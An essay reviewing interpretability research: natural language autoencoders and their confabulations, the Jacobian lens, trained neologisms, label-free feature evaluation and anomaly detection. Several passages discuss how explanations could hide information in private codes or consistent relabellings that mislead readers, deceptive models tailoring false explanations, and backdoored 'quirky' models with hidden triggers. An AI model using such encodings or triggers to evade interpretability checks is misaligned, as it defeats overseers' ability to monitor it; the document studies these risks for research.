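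When the verbalizer started as a plain copy of the model, it wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation vector as input. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on text summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance. Joint training raised this to 60–80% for three Claude models.

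### What a score of 0.6–0.8 means

Words can evidently carry much of the information in an activation, but the missing 0.2–0.4 doesn't measure how much of it has no name. The score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training steps, so longer training would probably have recovered more. Some of the rest may be noise, or detail that didn't fit into 500 tokens.

The recovered part doesn't consist of named features either, because a long passage doesn't show which words correspond to which feature. The reconstructor is also a copy of the model's own layers, up to the one under study. If the text quotes the original input, the reconstructor can process the quotation much as the model processed the input, and so recompute features that aren't described in the text. For example, it might rebuild the character-counting features from a quoted line, although nothing in the text is about counting.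 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations sometimes quote the input word for word, though this isn't the dominant pattern. So even a perfect score wouldn't show that every feature has a description in human words.

### Why the text doesn't have to be true

The loss compares only vectors, so it doesn't require the text to be readable. The verbalizer could write out the largest numbers in the activation, or use a private code, and still score well if the reconstructor could decode it. In early runs without the warm start, some NLAs drifted into garbled text even as their scores improved. The warm start and a penalty during training keep the text readable. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it learned in the warm start.

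Readable text can still mislead. Suppose the verbalizer always swaps "Monday" and "Tuesday", and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a human reader gets the days wrong. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this holds for any consistent relabelling, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean.

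Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But these tests could miss a code that swaps weekdays, because a paraphrase of "Tuesday" still refers to Tuesday.

*how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in which the warm start used deliberately implausible statements about the text. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although more than 99% of its statements were implausible. Even after a normal warm start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The content of an NLA's descriptions therefore depends heavily on the examples that the verbalizer first imitates.

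Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from describing what it does. They imagine an explanation that mentions words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

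### How much do the explanations invent?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes an explanation that quotes "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the prompt, although the prompt contained nothing like it. Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and checking important findings by other methods.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check the claims in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations against the input text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about specific details. For instance, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

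They then deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy. Deleting false claims on the right subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score that rewarded closeness to the subject rather than truth would produce this result. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly finds that reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

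*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The input text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. In one example, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two look enough like "Grizzell" that they may have helped the reconstructor.

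The explanations were still informative, since a language model given only the explanation picked the real continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support can also be true of the activation, because the activation may represent a word that the model hasn't written yet. The 76% to 93% may therefore overstate how often the explanations misdescribe the activation, although upcoming words can't account for the three wrong names given for one singer.

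Further training doesn't seem to solve this. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude NLAs, and it rose as reconstruction improved in three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained. They think part of the problem is that the reconstructor makes a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the options, but the two remaining directions cancel out, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer earns no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards text for narrowing down the possible activations. It kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in invented detail, though its reward doesn't require claims to be true either.

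Denamganaï tested whether explanations are accurate enough for a language model to tell a true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives with one or two false claims. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled explanations and 100% is perfect, the language model scored 12% with the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B. With the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. The Qwen explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account belonged to, with scores of 58% to 74%.

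In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Denamganaï also ran them without the hint to find out whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. A translation may therefore leave out something that is easy to name in ordinary language.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

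Researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentions rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then calculated

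Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

and added a scaled version of Δ to the real activation at the line break. With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The subtraction cancels much of what the two reconstructions share, including errors. The experiment therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a direction that affects the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the rest of the explanation was true. A useful control would be to edit an invented detail, such as the colour of the white jacket. If that edit steered the model just as well, we couldn't use successful steering to tell true claims from invented ones.

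A second experiment avoids putting the desired answer into the text. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. They see this as evidence about what the model believes, but Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the edit acts like a new instruction penalising even numbers. The result was also brittle and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

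I find a case without any steering more convincing, because the researchers could check it without trusting the explanations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

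### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on questions with known answers, for instance about a hidden instruction or the tokens just before the activation, without requiring it to reconstruct the activation.

An oracle is convenient for checking a specific suspicion, but a researcher has to think of the question, as with a probe. Asking whether Claude took an English-speaking user for a Russian would have been hard to think of. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on narrow data,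 so better ones may do this less. But when Denamganaï replaced NLA explanations with an oracle's answers to a general question, the score for recognising true accounts was still only 19%.

### States that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that make a model more likely to use a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in an activation affect the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, which turns an activation h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

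scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into token scores, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The method, called the Jacobian lens, gives each token its own direction. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. The researchers use the term J-space for the activations that such small combinations can express.

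When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, where information becomes available for report and reasoning when many parts of the brain can use it.

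The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations, but the rest isn't necessarily made up of concepts without names. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers remove the most active J-space directions, Claude still writes fluently and answers multiple-choice questions, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappears. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space makes Claude misidentify the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish.

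Claude can also count characters outside the J-space. When it continues a passage with lines of fixed width, no numbers appear in the lens, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When Claude is asked how long a line is, numbers do appear, and the same replacement changes its answer from 46 to 65. People can describe the counting features in a phrase, even though the model can use them without having that phrase ready to output. Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space also mostly concern grammar and low-level bookkeeping, so much of this processing may be familiar to people.

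Share of variance is a poor guide to importance here too. The researchers split Claude's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the smaller part for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger part.

There is good evidence that Claude reasons in human concepts on the questions tested, but the hidden steps in those questions have short names, such as "spider" or "China". A step without a name would have no direction in the lens, so it couldn't be included in this kind of test. The researchers acknowledge that the lens splits "prompt injection" into two words and that they can't make sense of some readouts, which could be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise. In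 *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the J-space a "reportable subframe". That description fits the evidence well because it doesn't imply that the model reasons only with what it can report.

### Would a translation reveal a concept that people lack?

The main objection to all these methods is that a translator limited to human language will give a human-sounding account of anything. This is true of the style, because NLA training starts from fluent summaries and penalises departures from them, but the content isn't arbitrary. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had each learned to conceal a secret word. Translating the difference between a model's activations and those of the original model revealed the word in most cases.

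The answer in that test was an ordinary word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also translated vectors that they built by adding and subtracting words to form analogies. The translations usually included the word that completed the analogy but rarely the one they had subtracted, so a reader would get a sensible translation with part of the vector's content missing.

The same could happen with an unfamiliar concept. Suppose a model had a feature for mammals and the verbalizer had no word for them. It might leave the feature out, write "animals", or list whales, bats and mice. The list could help a reader work out the concept, but the other two would hide it, and all three could appear in equally fluent text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it.

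Researchers could test the objection on sparse autoencoder latents. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that a verbalizer sometimes gives passable descriptions of latents, though they don't know why this works. A test could give the verbalizer latents with good labels, latents that nobody has managed to label, and random directions, then measure how well each description predicts activity in new passages. If all the descriptions were fluent but only those of the already labelled latents predicted activity well, the objection would be largely right.

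If the reconstruction error, h − R(z), fell mainly on unlabelled latents, even after matching them with labelled ones for strength and frequency, then translation into words would probably be losing the unlabelled latents in particular. The comparison should exclude explanations that quote or closely paraphrase the input, because the reconstructor could recompute the unlabelled latents from those.

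## Would new words help people and models share concepts?

Someone describing a model's concept in existing words may have to write a list, such as "whales, bats and mice", where the model has a single concept. When people lack a word for something, they often coin one, such as "doomscrolling". In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that AI researchers should do the same. They see interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines, whose concepts differ. A new word, or neologism, could teach a model a precise human concept or let people refer to a concept the model already has.

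A useful word applies often enough to be worth learning, but not so often that it gives the listener no information, as with "thing". A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to be useful in this way, while a statement like "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for position" is too broad to predict its moves. Chess players' own words, such as "fork" and "pin", fall in between. People can also combine words they know, using "house" to make "houseboat" and "courthouse". But the concept must be within the learner's reach, an idea that Hewitt and colleagues take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. They think this is why world champions were good students for AlphaZero's chess concepts.

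New labels help keep people from assuming that a feature like the "sentiment neuron" matches a human concept. But they can also mislead, because an ordinary concept can look alien if its only name is "concept 37".

### Objections to new words

New words might be unnecessary, because larger models may come to share our concepts anyway. Models have already gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poems and working code. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen instead, but even if they are right, new words might not help. For example, people couldn't sort photographs by the faint patterns behind adversarial examples even if someone coined a word for them.

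Another objection is that existing words are enough if the phrases are long enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be true, but ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Their example suggests that understanding AI with existing words would be slow and awkward, which is a weaker claim than their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. The weaker claim still matters, because people can't reason easily with concepts that each take a page to state.

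Some evidence also suggests that a word can be more useful to a language model than its definition. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three examples of a logical operation and asked them to complete a new case. For XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, adding the word "XOR" to the examples improved accuracy much more than adding a description of the rule. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the word nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models have probably seen many more examples of its use. They would have seen even fewer uses of a newly coined word, so its value would depend on the examples given with it.

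Other researchers would prefer a complete map of a network's features and circuits, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply that such a map would be unmanageable for large models, and that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without fully understanding the worm. The comparison is loose, because researchers know every number in a network exactly and can rerun the network as often as they like. But Hewitt and colleagues are right that people would still need a summary of the map, as they do with attribution graphs. A map could also help researchers decide which new words to coin, so the two approaches don't really compete.

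### How a model learns a new word

A language model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a new word to the vocabulary as one token and trains only that token's embedding. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

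The training data never defines the word. Each example contains a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, along with one answer that shows the desired behaviour and one ordinary answer. Training adjusts the embedding to minimise

loss = −ln σ(β(g − r)) − ln σ(βg)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant. Here g is how much the log probability of the desired answer has risen since training began, and r is the same for the ordinary answer.

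The first term rewards the model for favouring the desired answer over the ordinary one. The second discourages it from widening the gap while making both answers less likely, which led to garbled text in early experiments. Suppose β is 0.2. Before training, g and r are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If g rises to 5 and r falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. If g instead falls to −5 and r to −15, the gap is the same, but the loss is 1.44, slightly higher than at the start.

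### How well did the words work?

The researchers trained words for seven behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They used 700 questions, with three sets of answers to each, and tested the words on 100 new questions. They measured success by

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers average 42.9 sentences, and the training answers, which were meant to be one sentence long, average 1.2 because a few run longer. A word that lowered the average to 7 sentences would close 86% of the gap (35.9/41.7).

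They also asked Gemma what each word meant, which they call self-verbalisation. Gemma might make something up, so they tested its answers by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether Gemma's behaviour stayed the same. They call this plug-in evaluation.

| Behaviour | New word | Long definition | First synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
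| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long definitions did almost as well as the words themselves, which is impressive because Gemma had never seen a description of any of them. But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the final versions by combining Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into one instruction. The questions contained the request "Give me a ___ answer", so Gemma's replies often showed the behaviour as well as describing it. In one reply, Gemma described its flattering answers as "almost robotic", while other replies were full of compliments. Gemini could have worked out the definition from those compliments. Researchers could check this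 by giving Gemini ordinary answers that use the word, with no questions about its meaning, and testing whether its definition works equally well.

The plug-in test also checks only whether a definition has the right effect on a score. For wrong answers, the definition included instructions for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters. The definition closed 127% of the gap, since gibberish is not a correct answer. But the training answers came from a model told to be factually wrong or "fatally flawed", and someone who read only the definition might expect nonsense rather than a plausible mistake.

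### "Give me a lack answer"

The idea for the plug-in test came from an early experiment with a word trained on one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its output presented the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed synonyms including "no", "absence" and "lack". None of these means "one sentence", so the result looked like a failure.

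Hewitt and colleagues tried "lack" anyway, adding "Give me a lack answer" after each question. Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. Its tiramisu recipe, after a short introduction, read "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, though that model had never been given the trained word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models.

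*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, adds that asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" may therefore have captured something about the style of the training answers that their obvious name doesn't convey.

Other words that Gemma suggested for one-sentence answers had very different effects. "Statement" cut the average to 7.0 sentences and "text" cut it to 17.7, but "record" left it at 42.8, so an odd request doesn't always shorten the answer. It would still help to know how often a random noun shortens answers as much as "lack" does. The researchers also didn't test whether the synonym is "machine-only". A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and write less. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so testing other companies' models would show how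 widely the effect is shared.

Some of the other synonyms probably reflect how training began, because each new embedding started as a copy of the one for "accurate" or "single". The short-answer word started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word that made Gemma say "like" constantly started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", none of which closed more than 2% of the gap. Researchers could train each word from several starting points and trust only the synonyms that recur.

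### Would a plain instruction do the same job?

The researchers produced the training answers for these behaviours by giving a strong model instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so each new word already had an English translation. This makes Gemma's definitions easy to check, but it also means the experiment mostly renames known behaviours. The same is true of five more complex concepts, such as references to islands or to payments. On a scale from 0 to 2, answers with the new words averaged 1.79, compared with 1.82 for the training answers, which Gemma wrote from ordinary descriptions of the concepts.

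In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) made the comparison more directly with another small model, Mistral 7B. For answers of under 50 words, their new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, a second new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. When asked to explain the second word, Mistral sometimes produced made-up words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were probably failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had never been trained to write. If so, they are not names for alien concepts.

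New words have helped most where a weak model couldn't follow ordinary instructions. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for answers of 600 to 1,000 words. It never produced one in their tests, but it often did when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request. They also asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Choosing each number with equal probability would find it 69% of the time within ten guesses. A word trained to produce varied answers spread the model's guesses much more widely.

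Stronger models seem to have less need for trained words. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a behaviour in the prompt instead of training a word, Gemma-3-4B closed an average of 46% of the gap across five behaviours, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. With trained words, Gemma closed about 100% of the gap on the same five behaviours.

Combining new words has had mixed results. Park and colleagues found that the child-friendly word closed only 23% of the gap when used with the word for short answers. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, pairs of words worked better when the training requests varied in wording (76%, compared with 52%), but a penalty meant to keep the embeddings small undid nearly all of that gain. Berthon and colleagues trained each word on tasks that combined its skill with others the model already had, and separately trained words then worked together. A model seems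 to need training on a new word in varied contexts before it can use the word flexibly.

The model also doesn't use most of these words in its replies, although it can read them. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, however, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models to both recognise and write a new word, and then used it as a label in further training.

### What a model calls good, and what it finds likely

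Two of the trained words are more interesting because they stand for a model's judgement, not a behaviour that researchers described in advance. For the first, Hewitt and colleagues had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma write seven answers to each question and rate them from 1 to 5. They then trained a word to favour the highest-rated answer over the lowest. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive, richly worded text. When asked for "extremely not" good answers, it gave refusals, even to a request for a tiramisu recipe. This fits the low scores that Gemma often gave its own refusals.

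Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 for answers requested with the new word and 3.2 for answers requested with its negation. That shows that the word and its negation have different effects, though the refusals alone could account for the difference. Gemma gives most answers a 4, so the answers that averaged 3.8 may be no better than its usual ones. Hewitt and colleagues don't report scores for answers requested without the word or with plain "good", so we can't tell whether the word captured anything that "good" doesn't.

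The second word stands for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns high probability. An answer counted if its average log probability per byte (roughly a character) was at least 0.03 higher than a reference answer's. If both answers are 100 characters long, it must be at least about 20 times as probable as the reference. People have no simple description of which answers pass. Hewitt and colleagues trained this word in Gemma-3-4B together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. The "likely" word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt.

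The word may partly just mean "short", though.

| New words in the request | Answers that were short | Answers that Gemini found likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 74% | 72% |
| Likely | 63% | 67% |
| Likely and numerical | 4% | 24% |
| Short, likely and numerical | 39% | 67% |

Asking for short answers produced likely ones slightly more often than asking for likely answers did. Hewitt and colleagues point out that few answers were short when they asked for likely, numerical ones, so the model wasn't just shortening its answers. But few of those answers were likely either. The last row supports their view better, because at least 28% of its answers were likely without being short. A fairer test would compare answers of the same length.

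Even if the word captures more than length, so far it has helped Gemma imitate Gemini's preferences but hasn't helped people understand them. For that, a person would need to learn from the word, or from Gemma's account of it, to predict which of two new answers Gemini finds more likely.

### Learning a concept in conversation

A model could teach people such a concept by acting as a tutor. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model work out what a person knows, offer explanations without waiting for the right question, and adjust them over a long conversation, so that the person comes to understand the model better. They imagine a talking chess program that introduces an idea called "super_chess_37" through puzzles chosen for one player's weaknesses. The player could ask why a move fails, which AlphaZero's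 human students couldn't do. The paper reports no experiment.

It does propose a sensible test, in which the person sees new cases after the conversation and predicts how the model would classify them. For the "good" word, that would mean predicting which answers Gemma rates highly. If researchers can't get the model's classification, they can check whether the person has improved at the task, for instance by looking at a chess player's rating.

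A model may not describe its own concepts accurately. Kim and colleagues accept that models mostly don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers often can't explain the grammar they use. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a clear example. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that an interpretation reached through conversation depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes it hard to reproduce, and that fluent reasons may have little to do with the real computation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for other people to check. This would give them something to compare, but the summary could repeat the same mistakes.

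A deceptive model would be worse, because it could adapt a false explanation to the listener. Kim and colleagues recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers change its internal activity, to see whether its explanations still fit what it does. They compare this to surgeons talking to patients during brain surgery.

The prediction test avoids part of the problem because it checks what people have learned without assuming that the explanation was true, but it needs a comparison group. Researchers could show people pairs of answers that Gemma had rated differently and ask which one it had rated higher. Pairs are better than single ratings because someone who always guessed 4 would often get single ratings right. Half the people could discuss the concept with Gemma first, and the others could spend the same time studying rated examples.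 If both groups did equally well, the examples would be enough to teach the concept without the conversation.

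## What can be done with a feature that no words describe?

People can often recognise something they can't describe, such as a friend's voice. Similarly, someone who has seen enough examples of an unlabelled feature might be able to tell where it will be active next. Researchers can also study what the feature does in the network without finding a phrase for it.

### Picking the passage that doesn't belong

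A latent may score low in automated labelling because its label is poor, rather than because the latent makes no sense to people. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid this problem by not using labels. They call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively, well enough to tell passages that activate it from passages that don't.

In their main test, a person sees five short passages. Four activate the latent and have the active words highlighted. The fifth activates only other latents and has random words highlighted. The person has to find this intruder, which guessing would do 20% of the time. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength, so the researchers can score weak and strong activations separately.

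Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from the very small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Each latent had only about 10 to 20 human trials, so a single latent's score of 65% could easily be off by 12 points.

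Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order as the people did (a correlation of 0.85), but mostly with lower scores. If the latents often followed patterns that only a machine can detect, Claude should have scored higher than the people on some of them. The result is only mild evidence against such patterns, because Claude learned from human text and may miss the same things that people do.

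Two common scores that depend on a written label correlated less well with the human results (0.69 and 0.50). Some latents may therefore make sense to people despite poor labels. But the tasks also differ, and Paulo and Belrose don't report separate results for latents whose labels failed.

The test is also fairly easy. Someone who thinks the "coff" feature means "coffee" could still pick out an intruder about shipping. A stricter version would use near misses as intruders, such as a passage about espresso that never contains "coff". Even that version couldn't show that the network had learned anything, because latents that respond to a single word are common in random networks and would be very easy to recognise.

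### Other descriptions that need no label

The closest substitute for a definition is a set of examples and near misses, such as the AlphaZero puzzles that the grandmasters studied. The set should include examples that activate the feature only weakly. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so much more weakly than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time when the other four were among the strongest, so strong activations often share something that weak ones lack. Examples can teach people which inputs activate a feature, but not what the network uses the feature for.

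Researchers can generate pictures that strongly activate a feature in an image model, as they did for the high-low frequency detectors. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does this for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures can reveal a visual pattern that nobody has a word for. But a feature may respond to several patterns, and one picture might show only one of them. Real photographs may be more helpful. Paulo and Belrose cite a study by Borowski and colleagues (2020) in which natural images explained a network's activations better than generated ones.

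A latent's connections provide a description that requires no examples at all. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from the two directions that every latent has. The autoencoder uses the first, r, to read how active the latent should be, and adds the second, w, to the activation it rebuilds. For each token t, they calculate

input score = r · eₜ

output score = norm(w) · uₜ

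where eₜ is the vector that represents t when it enters the model, uₜ is the vector the model uses to score t as a possible next token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Tokens with high input scores tend to activate the latent, and the latent makes tokens with high output scores more likely. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, for example, favours "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models pass on the output side. The other three quarters may still represent human concepts. Each of the three cut-offs is the median for one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. A latent for the Byzantine Empire might also fail, because "Constantinople" and "emperor" are spelled differently.

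Some latents affect which tokens the model takes information from. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier tokens, and takes more information from tokens whose keys match the query. Liu and Deng calculated how each latent would change the queries and keys in the next layer, then switched off latents that seemed to specialise in this. Switching off latents that focus a head on a few targets changed its attention far more than switching off matched latents, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161 across the tests. For latents that attract attention, the ratios were 9 to 37.

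We can accurately describe a latent that has no sensible label by what it does, such as "directs this head to tokens where latent 512 is active". This description is less useful if nobody understands latent 512 either. It also covers only the next layer's attention, while a latent can affect many later layers.

Researchers can measure a latent's effects by switching it off or turning it up and watching how the output changes. This shows what depends on the latent, but not what normally activates it.

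A feature's position among other features can also help show what it responds to. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes families of features that differ along one variable, such as angle or hue. If members of a family respond to edges at 0°, 30°, 90° and 120°, an unlabelled one between the 30° and 90° features probably responds at about 60°. But closeness can mislead, because superposition can give unrelated features partly similar directions (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

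### An invented case: latent 4117

Imagine a latent that is active in essays, recipes and business letters. Its automated label, "lists and instructions", predicts its activity hardly better than guessing. A researcher collects passages that activate the latent and edits each one until the latent becomes inactive. She finds that it is active after "There are two reasons for this" until the second reason appears, but inactive after "There are two dogs in the yard". In recipes, it is active from "set half the sauce aside" until the cook uses the rest of the sauce.

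The researcher then tests whether people can learn the pattern. One group studies 30 pairs of original and edited passages, another gets the automated label, and a third studies pairs for an unrelated latent. All three groups then sort new passages, half of which activate the latent. They get 84%, 58% and 51% right. The first group has learned something that the label doesn't convey, but its members describe it in different ways, as "suspense", "unfinished lists" or "waiting".

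The examples suggest that the latent helps the model finish what it has started. The researcher tests this by giving the model 100 essays that promise two reasons but stop after the first.

| Change to the model | Essays in which it gives a second reason |
| --- | --- |
| None | 91 |
| Latent 4117 switched off | 47 |
| A matched latent switched off | 89 |

The researcher also turns the latent up in 100 essays that already contain both reasons. The model adds a third reason in 38 of them, compared with 5 after an equally strong push in a random direction.

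Next, the researcher writes down predictions for new kinds of text before checking them. In computer code, the latent should be active after the program opens a file and inactive once the program closes it. This prediction is right in 44 of 50 cases. In detective stories, the latent should be active until the reader learns who committed the crime. That prediction is right in only 26 of 50 cases, about as good as guessing, so the latent doesn't cover every kind of unfinished business.

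The researcher names the latent "owed", for something a text has promised but not yet delivered. The name is provisional, so the researcher publishes it with the example pairs, the experiments, the failure on detective stories and the exact version of the model. Without these, readers might assume the latent concerns debts or moral duties. The latent is a compound if the phrase "promised but not yet delivered" lets newcomers sort passages as well as the examples did, and a teachable concept if it doesn't.

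### Monitoring a feature without knowing what it means

Researchers can't do this for millions of latents, but some safety checks don't require the latents to have names. A monitor could record every latent's activity and raise an alarm when the pattern is unusual.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this idea on two models they had trained to misbehave. The models answered correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and followed a faulty rule when it contained another. The researchers gave their detectors easy questions with the first kind of name as trusted examples. The detectors then had to flag the faulty-rule cases among harder questions with new names.

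One method counts the latents that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted ones. Another measures how far an activation h is from the trusted average μ:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ records how the trusted activations vary. If two independent entries normally vary by 1 and 10, being 5 above average adds 25 to the squared distance for the first entry but only 0.25 for the second. Neither method requires anyone to understand the features.

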